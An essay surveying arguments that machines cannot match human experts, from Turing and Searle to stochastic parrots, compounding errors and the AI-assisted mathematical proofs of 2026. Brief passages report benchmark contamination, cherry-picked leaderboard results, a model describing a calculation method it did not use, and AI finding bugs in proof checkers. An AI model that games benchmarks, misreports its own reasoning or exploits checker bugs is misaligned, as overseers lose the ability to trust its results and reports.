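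He then answered the objections he expected. Some people held that thinking belongs to the immortal soul, and he replied that an omnipotent God could presumably give a soul to a machine. He suspected that many others found the prospect dreadful and hoped it was impossible. He thought this feeling was probably strongest in intellectuals, who value thinking most, and that they needed consolation more than refutation.

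The most lasting objection is that "you will never make a machine do X". Turing's examples of X include having a sense of humour, learning from experience, using words properly, and enjoying strawberries and cream. He noticed that people rarely supported these claims, and guessed that they were generalising from the machines they had seen, each of which did one narrow job. Those machines were reasonable evidence about the next machine of the same kind, but very weak evidence about machines in general. People still argue this way, though they now rarely cite using words properly and more often cite learning on the job.

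In 1950, one objection to machine intelligence was that machines could not make mistakes. Turing pointed out that a machine whose parts all work perfectly can still reach a false conclusion, for instance by generalising from too few cases. Today's sceptics make the opposite objection, that machines do make such mistakes.

The objection from originality goes back to Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's proposed Analytical Engine had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing thought the evidence she had gave her no reason to believe otherwise. But he added that the Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could have mimicked any discrete-state machine that did originate things. He suggested building a machine that learns. The developers of a language model know how to order its training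 but not how to write the resulting model by hand, so Lovelace's description no longer fits. The mathematical discoveries that AI made in 2026 contradict the stronger claim that a machine can never do anything really new.

### Gödel's theorem

Turing also discussed an objection based on mathematical logic. The philosopher John Lucas developed this objection in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose made it famous in 1989.

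1. Suppose a mathematician recognises truths of arithmetic by some computation. Then there is a formal system F, a set of axioms with mechanical rules of proof, that yields exactly the truths this mathematician can recognise.
2. Kurt Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G that amounts to "F does not prove this sentence". If F is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction, then F doesn't prove G, and G is therefore true.
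3. The mathematician can follow this reasoning and so recognises that G is true.
4. The mathematician has now recognised a truth that F doesn't yield, which contradicts the supposition. Since F could be any such system, no computation can account for the mathematician.

The gap is in step 3. The mathematician has shown that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove this too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. Gödel also showed that a consistent system of this sort can't prove its own consistency, and for all anyone knows the mathematician is in the same position.

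F has to contain everything that one person would accept as true in arithmetic, and those beliefs may be inconsistent. Gottlob Frege, a founder of modern logic, built arithmetic on axioms he believed in, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed that they led to a contradiction. If F is inconsistent, it proves every sentence, including G, and the argument fails. Penrose replied that mathematicians can correct their slips, and that what matters is what they would accept on careful reflection. But nobody has shown that these idealised beliefs are consistent, or that we could ever identify the system that generates them.

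Turing had already made the same reply more briefly, saying that people merely assert that the human intellect escapes such limits. He also said that we can outdo only one machine at a time in this way, and that another machine might be able to answer the question the first one couldn't.

Even if Lucas and Penrose were right, their argument would show very little about whether machines could do expert work. A machine that could never assert its own Gödel sentence could still prove practically every theorem in the journals, because mathematicians derive nearly all of them from standard axioms that a computer can also use. The argument would not have ruled out the AI systems that now do mathematics, and it gives no reason to expect a limit on better ones.

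### The Chinese room

In his best-known argument, published in 1980, the philosopher John Searle imagines a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rule book. People pass in questions in Chinese, and the man follows the rules to match and copy symbols, then hands back answers that a native speaker could have written. Searle argues that the man is running a program for conversing in Chinese and still doesn't understand a word, so running a program is not enough for understanding.

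The standard reply to Searle's Chinese room argument is that the man in the room is only one part of the system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that even if the man memorised the rule book and did everything in his head, he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Philosophers have argued about it ever since.

The claim about smarter-than-human agents doesn't depend on whether Searle is right. He stipulates that the answers from his Chinese room are as good as a native speaker's, so his argument can't show that a program would give worse ones. If he is right, an agent might run a company's research department superbly without understanding anything, but that lack of understanding wouldn't help the company's competitors. Searle also accepted that machines can think, since he regarded the brain as a machine that does. He denied only that running a program is sufficient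 for thought.

People often assume that a lack of understanding limits performance. In *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, Bui (2025) draws partly on the Chinese room to argue that neural networks can't achieve genuine understanding, and that AGI therefore can't emerge from them at any scale. The conclusion follows if AGI requires genuine understanding by definition. If AGI only means being able to do the work, the argument also needs the premise that a system without understanding will eventually fail at some task. That may be true, but it is a prediction about behaviour, which the Chinese room doesn't support.

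The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of emotions it felt. In response, Turing imagined an examiner asking the machine about its sonnet, for instance whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day". He doubted that Jefferson would still dismiss the machine as an easy contrivance if it kept giving sensible answers. Turing acknowledged that consciousness is mysterious, but he didn't think we had to solve the mystery before deciding whether machines can think.

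### Skill that nobody can write down

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who began criticising AI in the 1960s, objected to researchers' attempts at the time to write intelligence down as explicit rules and facts. He argued that experts mostly don't work from rules. A good driver or chess player sees what the situation calls for and can't fully explain how. Adding more rules doesn't help, because someone also has to know which ones are relevant, and a rule for choosing among them raises the same problem. He concluded that a program made of explicit rules would never have an expert's skill.

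Dreyfus's argument has held up very well as a criticism of rule-based programs. Programmers never managed to write down how to recognise a face or reply naturally in conversation. Modern systems learn such skills from examples, so nobody has to state the rules. A trained network roughly resembles Dreyfus's expert, because its skill is spread over a vast number of connection strengths and not written as a list of rules. If his argument applied to computers in general, it would also rule out systems that recognise faces, which already exist.

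Dreyfus anticipated some of this, and later suggested that a network might need something like a human body and human needs before it would generalise as people do. More recently, Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue that practical intelligence operates unconsciously and that no relevant training data could ever exist. The claim about data is too strong, since a system that learns by trial and reward generates its own data as it practises. Much expert work done through a computer also leaves traces, such as drafts and corrections. But some expert skills, such as knowing when a meeting has gone wrong, leave few traces, and their tacit nature may well slow progress.

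### Complex systems that mathematics cannot capture

The main argument of Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith is more ambitious. They made it in a 2022 book and defended it again in October 2026. As materialists, they do not appeal to a soul.

1. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings. Such a system evolves, depends on context and has no stable set of possible states.
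2. Mathematics can describe complex systems only partially and for limited purposes.
3. Computers can do nothing except run mathematical models.
4. So no computer can reproduce the behaviour that human intelligence produces.

The main technical idea is ergodicity. Roughly, a process is ergodic if the average over one case, followed for long enough, equals the average across all cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example of a process that isn't ergodic, in which a gambler's money is multiplied each round by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. Averaged over all gamblers, money grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But the money of a gambler who wins half the time shrinks by about 5% a round, because √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949. If everyone starts with £100, after 100 rounds the average is about £13,000, while the typical gambler has about 50p.

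Developers judge a trained model by its average error on a sample of cases. Low error on the sample implies low error on future cases only if both come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that people and their surroundings are non-ergodic, so future cases never come from the same distribution as the sample, and a model's past performance doesn't guarantee that it will perform well in future.

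That last step is correct, but the lack of a guarantee does not make failure certain. People have no guarantee of success either when they take a job in an unfamiliar organisation.

The conclusion also concerns the wrong goal. An agent can match an expert by doing a task equally well, without reproducing what the expert's brain would have done. Chess programs, for example, beat every grandmaster without modelling one. *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain behaviour mapping* (Ozkirli, 2025) argues that complexity may make it impossible to map measurements of the brain onto behaviour. If so, this would limit neuroscience and perhaps attempts to copy a brain into a computer. But evolution didn't need such a map to produce brains, nor do developers need one to train neural networks.

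Landgrebe and Smith could reply that the tasks belong to a complex world, where customers change their minds and laws change overnight. This is the stronger part of their case. But they also say that the human brain can respond adequately to such situations without preparation, and that this is what they mean by intelligence. On their view, no adequate mathematical model of the world exists, so the brain can't be using one. The brain is a physical object that copes without such a model, so they need a further reason why a trained network couldn't.

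They accept that partial models work, and give the example of language models that produce mostly correct syntax. Mathematics doesn't settle how good a partial model can get, so we have to find out by observation. They count dialogue among the capacities that express human complexity, and they argued in an earlier paper that AI models can't emulate its shifting contexts and intentions. If that means machines can't do this at all, it would have ruled out the long conversations people now have with them every day. If it means only that machine dialogue will have flaws, it doesn't rule out expert performance.

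Their 2026 paper also criticizes the evidence from benchmarks, and much of the criticism is fair. SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, became a standard measure of coding ability, and leading models scored nearly 80%. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, after its staff found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. On a newer test with code that was not publicly available, leading models at first scored about 23%, though Landgrebe and Smith note that its tasks were also harder. They add that some companies privately tested many versions of a model on a popular leaderboard and published only the best result.

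But OpenAI's staff also looked closely at 138 of the problems, chosen because a strong model did not reliably solve them, and found serious faults in 59.4% of these, including tests that rejected correct solutions. Such faults make a model look worse than it is.

Landgrebe and Smith say that flawed benchmarks don't prove their thesis, because the thesis is about what no machine will ever do and the flaws are in particular tests. To their credit, they also predict that tests which developers constantly renew and keep out of training will show that machines can't cope with sequences absent from their training material. AI systems have now solved some problems that nobody had solved when the models were trained, which is about as strict a test of this prediction as one could ask for.

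### A claimed proof that learning is intractable

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, accept that thinking may be a kind of computation. They claim to prove that nobody can find the right computation by machine learning in any realistic amount of time.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data on how people behave and every learning method anyone could ever invent. For a situation s, let B_s be the set of things a human might do, out of a set B of all possible behaviours. Dr. Ingenia wants an algorithm A of limited size such that

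Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

The fraction is the chance of picking a human-like behaviour at random, n is the length of the description the situation needs, and ε(n) is a margin that may shrink as n grows, but not too fast. So the algorithm only has to be somewhat more human-like than random choice, and Dr. Ingenia only has to succeed some of the time.

The proof relies on another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. The task is to decide, from samples of inputs with yes-or-no labels, whether some small, efficient program predicts the labels perfectly or no small program does noticeably better than chance, given a promise that one of the two is true. Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this is intractable, meaning that the time it takes grows out of all proportion to the length of the inputs. If Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method, one could feed it these samples as if they were situations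 and behaviours, then test the program it produced on fresh samples. A result better than chance would mean that the perfect program exists. This would solve an intractable problem quickly, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that there is no such learning method.

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy found the flaw, which he explains in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024). Dr. Ingenia's method only had to work on human behaviour, which is highly structured. But the samples in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, including ones that scramble their inputs like a cryptographic code. A method that learns human behaviour could fail on those, so there would be no contradiction. If the method does have to work on every such distribution, the proof works, but it shows only that no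 method can learn everything, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

Guerzhoy also shows that the proof would rule out things machines already do. The mathematics stays the same if "human-like behaviour" becomes "the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a standard collection, yet neural networks have been labelling those photographs well since 2012. The proof would even imply that learning to tell dark images from bright ones is intractable.

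*Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) discusses a similar argument about mathematics, which claims that discovering proofs is inherently hard because the general problem is provably complex. But the general problem has infinitely many instances, and those that interest mathematicians may be much easier than the worst cases.

To repair the proof, van Rooij and colleagues would need to describe human behaviour precisely in mathematical terms and show that this particular distribution is hard to learn. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved this, not that the distribution is easy to learn.

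The low standard that van Rooij and colleagues set, doing better than chance, creates another problem for them. Suppose a behaviour is a written reply of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters. Almost all of the 2^1000 possible replies are gibberish, so chance level is practically zero, and a chatbot that gives an acceptable reply half the time exceeds it by nearly 50 percentage points. van Rooij and colleagues claim that existing systems fail even this standard because those systems go wrong in exponentially many situations, but a system can do that and still perform far better than chance. Success at today's lengths doesn't refute their theorem, because intractability concerns how the computation required grows as situations become more complex. For the same reason, the theorem sets no limit at any particular length, including the length that expert work requires.

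Guerzhoy (2026) points out in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* that physical processes on Earth did produce creatures with human-level language. If no physical process can tractably do that, then either computer scientists are wrong about which problems are intractable, or we are the result of an exponentially unlikely accident, as in Shulman and Bostrom's lucky-planet scenario. A defender of the theorem could reply that evolution didn't work by learning from samples of human behaviour, so the difficulty of that method doesn't apply to evolution. But engineers could also use methods that don't depend on imitating people, such as reinforcement learning with an automatic check, which is already available.

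## Whether predicting text rules out reasoning and discovery

Some people accept that machines could match human experts but think language models never will. Probably the most common reason is that in pretraining a model only learns to predict the next piece of text. On this view, a language model is a very good version of phone autocomplete. Its sentences look like reasoning because its training data is full of people's reasoning, and it will fail whenever a problem needs something the data doesn't contain.

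### The octopus and the parrot

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave a careful version of the argument in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and takes B's place. When A describes a catapult she has built for coconuts, the octopus can pass as B by sending vague congratulations. But when a bear attacks A and she asks how to defend herself with only some sticks, the octopus can't help because it doesn't know what a bear or a stick is.

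Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them, which usually concerns something outside language. Because text contains only the expressions, they conclude that a system trained on text alone has no way to learn what speakers intend. When they gave the bear problem to GPT-2, a model from 2019, its answers were useless.

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot" and describes a language model as stitching together sequences of words according to how they usually combine, without reference to meaning. Most of the paper is about other concerns, such as energy use and the biases in huge collections of web text, and these don't depend on the parrot claim.

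In *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, a 2023 essay in the *New York Times*, Noam Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull treat the ability to explain as the mark of real thought. In their example, a system trained on descriptions may predict that an apple will fall when you open your hand, but a person can also explain why it falls and what would have happened in other circumstances. They also argue that such systems learn with equal ease both real languages and ones that no human could acquire. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues tested this claim in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024) by training small models on ordinary English and on English scrambled in ways found in no human language. The models learned ordinary English more easily.

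Together these works make a serious argument. Text records the outward form of people's thinking, and a system trained to predict that form will learn whatever regularities predict it best. Its training doesn't require it to learn the thinking as well. On a truly new problem, the familiar forms no longer lead to the answer, so we should expect the system to produce something that sounds right but is wrong.

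Today's chatbots give sensible advice about bears, but that doesn't refute the octopus argument, because they were trained on a great deal of text about bears, while the octopus had only A and B's messages. A fair test has to use problems whose answers nobody has written down.

### What good prediction takes

Suppose a training text contains this short proof: "The last digits of the powers of 7 repeat in the cycle 7, 9, 3, 1. Dividing 2026 by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, so the last digit of 7^2026 is 9." A model that has learned only that the answer must be 1, 3, 7 or 9 gives the final 9 a probability of one quarter, for a loss of −log₂(1/4) = 2 bits. A model that follows the argument can give it 99%, for a loss of about 0.01 bits. Memorising answers wouldn't help much, because the exponent could be any number. To do well on all texts of this kind, the model has to carry out the calculation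 or something equivalent to it.

Likewise, to predict the last line of a longer proof well, a model must do whatever is needed to get there from the earlier lines. The training objective scores the prediction and doesn't restrict how the network produces it.

The ability of the people who wrote the text doesn't set a ceiling on the model's ability either, because predicting text perfectly would sometimes take more skill than writing it did. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky made this point in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). For example, a person can write "8,633 = 89 × 97" by picking the two primes and multiplying them, which is easy. A model predicting that text is given 8,633 first and has to find the factors, which is harder.

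But training won't necessarily produce reasoning just because reasoning improves prediction. If one piece of text in 10,000 requires a step like working out the last digit of 7^2026, getting all of these right instead of guessing among four candidates lowers the average loss by only 0.0002 bits per piece. Learning grammar and common facts lowers it much more, so pretraining may leave the rarer skill only partly learned.

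McCoy, Yao and colleagues found signs of this in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023). They asked GPT-4 to decode messages in a simple cipher that shifts each letter along the alphabet. It succeeded 51% of the time when the decoded message was a likely English sentence and 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one, although the procedure is the same. The parrot argument predicts such failures, and anyone who rejects it should admit that GPT-4 was partly guessing a likely-sounding answer.

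### Looking inside the network

Researchers can also look inside the network for evidence that it has learned more than word patterns. In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Li, Hopkins and colleagues described a classic example, Othello-GPT. They trained this small model on lists of moves from 20 million randomly generated games of Othello, a board game in which players capture each other's discs. Without being given a board or the rules, it learned to predict legal moves with an error rate of about 0.01%. It did nearly as well on games with an opening move that the researchers had removed from its training data.

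The researchers then trained a second, much smaller network to read the state of the board from Othello-GPT's internal activity, and it got about 98% of the squares right. To test whether Othello-GPT used this representation or only produced it as a by-product, they changed the activity to correspond to a board with one disc flipped. The model began to predict the moves that were legal on the altered board, which showed that it was using the representation to choose its moves.

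Othello has only 64 squares and simple rules, so the result might not carry over to language. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reports experiments on a commercial language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features representing Texas on the way to answering "Austin". When the researchers replaced those features with ones for California, it answered "Sacramento". The model also prepared for the end of a line before writing it, although it produces text one piece at a time. Before it began the second line of a rhyming couplet, candidate rhymes such as "rabbit" were already active, and it wrote a different line if the researchers suppressed that word.

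The same work has findings that a sceptic could use. To add 36 and 59, the model combined a rough estimate of the total with an exact calculation of the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, it imitated a schoolbook explanation and described carrying the one, which was not the method it had used. The researchers also got a satisfying account of the model's workings for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

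A network can also predict well with a poor grasp of what produces its data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a network on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted the orbits well, but when they trained it a little further to predict the forces on the planets, its answers implied a nonsensical law, nothing like Newton's. Networks that predict sequences sometimes build a working model of what produced them and sometimes learn only rules of thumb. Those that build a working model refute the claim that training on prediction can yield only surface patterns, but they don't show how deep the understanding goes in any particular case.

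### Learning from success

The autocomplete comparison also leaves out reinforcement learning. On verifiable tasks, whose results a computer can check, the model attempts a problem many times, and training adjusts the network to make the successful attempts more likely. The reward depends on whether the attempt succeeds, not on how closely it resembles the training text, so a wrong answer to a math problem gets no reward, however fluent it is.

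In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning with automatic checks to a pretrained model, without first showing it worked examples of reasoning. The model's score on a demanding American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its solutions grew longer, and it increasingly went back over its work and tried other approaches.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues raised the good objection that reinforcement learning seems to make a pretrained model's existing abilities more reliable without adding new ones. They let pretrained models attempt each problem up to hundreds of times and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. Given enough attempts, these models solved at least as many problems as the versions trained further with reinforcement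 learning. Liu, Diao and colleagues reported the opposite in *ProRL* (2025), where much longer reinforcement learning let a model solve problems that its pretrained version did not solve in any number of attempts.

Even if Yue and colleagues are right about the models they tested, a model that becomes more reliable at steps it could already find can solve long problems it would almost never have solved before. Suppose a proof needs ten steps in a row and a model finds each one 10% of the time. It completes the proof about once in ten billion attempts. If training raises the rate for each step to 90%, it completes the proof about 35% of the time.

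### Errors that add up

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who was for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in talks in 2023 that long chains of reasoning are precisely where language models must fail. Let e be the chance that any given piece of text takes the answer off the path to a correct one. The chance that an answer of n pieces is correct is then

P = (1 − e)^n.

With a 1% error rate per step, the chance of getting through 100 steps without an error is 0.99^100, or about 37%. For 1,000 steps it is about 0.004%. LeCun concluded that the problem is inherent in producing text one piece at a time and that no amount of training would remove it.

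The arithmetic is right, but the formula assumes that every step has the same independent chance of error and that errors are never corrected. The argument depends mostly on the second assumption. A language model can't erase what it has written, but it can write that the last step was wrong and try another. An agent can also run a program, read the error message and fix the fault.

Suppose each step still has a 1% chance of going wrong, but once the work has gone wrong there is a 10% chance at each step of noticing and repairing it. In the long run the share of time on track, x, settles where the two flows balance:

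0.01x = 0.1(1 − x), so x = 0.1/0.11 ≈ 91%.

That holds after 1,000 steps or a million, whereas LeCun's formula gives 0.004% after 1,000.

This is too optimistic, since some mistakes can't be repaired, such as deleting the only copy of a file. If one error in a hundred is of that kind, the chance that the agent is on track is about 83% after 1,000 steps and 37% after 10,000. The chance still decays as LeCun describes, but a hundred times more slowly. His argument shows that it matters how often an agent makes mistakes it can't detect or undo, but it doesn't show that there is a limit to how low that rate can go.

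A model's errors can make further errors more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) found that models made more mistakes when their context already contained mistakes of their own. Larger models had the same problem, but models trained to reason before answering largely avoided it.

### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025 *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, seemed to show reasoning models failing in the way LeCun would expect. The researchers used four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise step by step. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution with n discs takes 2^n − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of people cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. The other two puzzles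 involved jumping checkers and stacking blocks.

Ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models on easy puzzles, but the reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty. Beyond a certain difficulty, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. As the puzzles approached that difficulty, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the correct procedure for the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped. Many readers took these results as proof that the reasoning was fake.

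Alex Lawsen, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, answered in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a short reply he wrote with Claude, partly as a joke. He pointed out that the Tower of Hanoi test required models to print every move. Solving it with 13 discs takes 8,191 moves, and at about ten tokens (pieces of text) per move, the answer would exceed the models' 64,000-token limit. He also noted that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, yet the researchers had counted models as failing when they didn't solve it. When he asked instead for a program that would print the moves for 15 discs, the models he tried wrote one.

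The point about River Crossing is decisive for the cases it covers. Output limits explain less than people assumed, because the models were already failing the Tower of Hanoi at about ten discs, where the full list of 1,023 moves fits easily. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues repeated both tests in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). When given only solvable versions of River Crossing, the models handled more than 100 pairs. They still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs, even when they could work through it in stages.

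The Apple paper found a real weakness in models' ability to carry out a long procedure by hand without mistakes. To print 1,023 correct moves in half its attempts, without correcting any, a model needs an error rate below about 0.07% per move. Most people would fail at this too, and would sensibly write a program if allowed. The experiment provides much less evidence about whether a model can find a method that nobody has given it.

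### The mathematics of 2026

Mathematics offers a way to test the octopus argument. Nobody had written down proofs of the great open problems, and a computer can check a proof regardless of how convincing it sounds. Mathematicians do this with software such as Lean, a programming language in which every step of an argument must be explicit. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows.

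In May 2026 an OpenAI model resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a fairly well-known question. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the journalist Kai Williams (2026) calls the next six months the craziest in the history of mathematics.

The first concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = ν∇²u − ∇p + f, with ∇·u = 0.

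Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p the pressure, ν the viscosity and f any outside force. The question was whether a flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth or can "blow up", reaching infinite speed somewhere in a finite time. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. In September, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had found such a blowup in three dimensions (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 2026).

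People at OpenAI chose the problem and launched the agents after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two of the prize problems. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes the company's account, in which the agents reached their solution in about 88 hours and another model took 17 more to put the proof into Lean and verify it. The rumour turned out to be about Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had spent almost a year on related problems with help from both companies' models. OpenAI says its researchers and agents saw none of their work, but that it can't rule out that data derived from their use of its products helped improve its models.

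Alpöge and Buckmaster were themselves extending a human strategy. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) traces it to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who built solutions by adding small, rapidly varying corrections that the existing flow amplifies.

OpenAI's proof drew two complaints. Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reported that it seemed eligible for the prize only through a controversial loophole. The official wording of the problem also accepts a blowup driven by a smooth outside force. On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result, a blowup with no outside force, again with heavy use of AI and a proof in Lean. The other complaint was about the written version. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, describes work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that OpenAI's Lean proof doesn't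 correspond to its proof in English, so the Lean check supports the theorem but not the English proof.

On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds of manuscripts, each solving an open problem. The mathematician Olle Häggström notes in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (2026) that one of them concerned the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. The full hypothesis says that the zeta function equals zero only at points on one line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. Mathematicians knew that the other zeros had to lie within 1/2 of the line, and the AI proof reduced this to 3/8. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that this result already has most of the consequences for number theory that the full hypothesis would have. As late as 12 November, Torres reports, the mathematician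 Kevin Buzzard noted that nobody had yet run the full set of Lean checks on many of the October results.

The full Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and also describes the prime numbers. The version that Aaronson calls the easiest to understand is that the number of primes up to n differs by at most roughly √n from what you would expect if each whole number x had a 1/ln(x) chance of being prime. On 20 November Alpöge released a proof that he had found with Claude. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean and also covers the broader generalised Riemann hypothesis.

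Volunteers checked the proof within a day, as the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was part of Mathlib, Lean's public library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement and not a similar-looking one, and several separately written checkers accepted every step. Two of these checkers have themselves been mathematically proved never to accept a false proof. That mattered because AI had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers during 2026, as Joachim Breitner, who wrote one of the checkers, recalls in *Riemann con leche* (2026). He had not seen an agent try to exploit such a bug without being asked to.

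The human contribution was large. Alpöge worked with Claude for months. In his account, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he came up with the plan to combine two quite different ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he found the right place to try the same thing on the real problem. From there, he says, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." One crucial step repeats a construction, and Claude suggested so many repetitions that Alpöge expected other mathematicians to be astonished.

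### Is it really new?

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, calls the result amazing but objects that AI did not produce it alone and, as far as he can tell, could not have. He is right that a person guided the AI to this result, but human guidance can't explain all the new mathematics of 2026. OpenAI's agents worked for those 88 hours without a mathematician like Alpöge guiding them, and according to Quanta's reporting, which Torres summarises, most of the October results came from a single prompt.

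The agents also could not have succeeded just by generating enormous amounts of text until the checker accepted something. They wrote about 130 billion pieces of text for Navier–Stokes. With a vocabulary of 100,000 pieces, that is enough to try every sequence of two pieces, but far too few to try every sequence of three. The checker could only reject bad attempts, so to find a long proof in so few tries, the models must already have been giving good next steps a high probability.

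Checking explains why errors didn't pile up. By LeCun's formula, a 17-million-line proof with a 1% error rate per line would have about a 1 in 10^74,000 chance of being right. But Lean reports faulty steps, so the model can repair them before going on. This reliance on checking also limits how widely the result applies, because few tasks outside mathematics and programming can be checked as strictly and as often, and agents' judgment is weaker on open-ended work.

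The Riemann proof draws on a vast amount of existing number theory, and Alpöge calls its central argument a descendant of one by the mathematician Sergei Stepanov. Someone who sees the models as parrots could still call all this recombination, but mathematicians work like this too. Williams quotes Tao saying in March that people prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because proving it would take either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas that had seemed unrelated. Either finding such a connection counts as recombination, in which case recombination is enough for discovery, or it doesn't, and the models have done more than recombine.

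### Explanation, meaning and consciousness

The complaint by Chomsky and his coauthors about explanation still holds in a weaker form. Mathematicians want to know why a theorem is true, and at first they learned very little about that from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge published no readable paper, and *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he put the length of a written version at about 60,000 pages. Aaronson expects that it will take people years to extract the ideas.

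AI can also help produce proofs that people can follow. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranks three results announced that day by how well people had digested them. The Riemann proof comes last. The top-ranked result is a readable proof about fluids without viscosity, which Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu wrote with heavy AI assistance.

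Bender and Koller's claim about meaning is harder to settle, because it depends on what meaning is. If a word means something only when a speaker uses it to communicate an intention, and language models have no intentions, then their words mean nothing, even in a correct proof. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), Mandelkern and Linzen suggest that a model's words may refer to things through the people who wrote its training text. You can likewise talk about Ada Lovelace without having met her, because your use of the name goes back through other speakers to people who had. The octopus is also a less accurate analogy for language models than it was in 2020, since developers now train models on images as well as text, and agents act on computers and observe the results.

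Proving theorems doesn't settle whether language models are conscious. Someone can agree with Searle that running a program isn't enough for understanding, or doubt that Claude experienced anything while it worked on the Riemann hypothesis, and still expect Claude to prove another theorem.

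## What it means for language models to be on the path

Someone can accept that language models reason and make discoveries but still deny that they lead to smarter-than-human agents. Yann LeCun denies this, as does Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding modern reinforcement learning. But being "on the path" can mean at least three different things.

- *Scale alone.* Language models will become smarter-than-human agents if developers just make them bigger and train them on more data with more compute.
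- *Foundation.* Smarter-than-human agents will have a language model at their core. Developers will add reinforcement learning, memory, tools and perhaps some ideas nobody has had yet.
- *Helper.* Smarter-than-human agents may work on quite different principles, but language models will bring them closer by writing code, doing research, and drawing in money and hardware that the next design can use.

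The case for early arrival doesn't require scale alone to be enough. Its premise about methods is close to the foundation claim, and if that premise is false, smarter-than-human agents could still arrive by the same date in the way the helper claim describes.

### What three-quarters of AI researchers doubted

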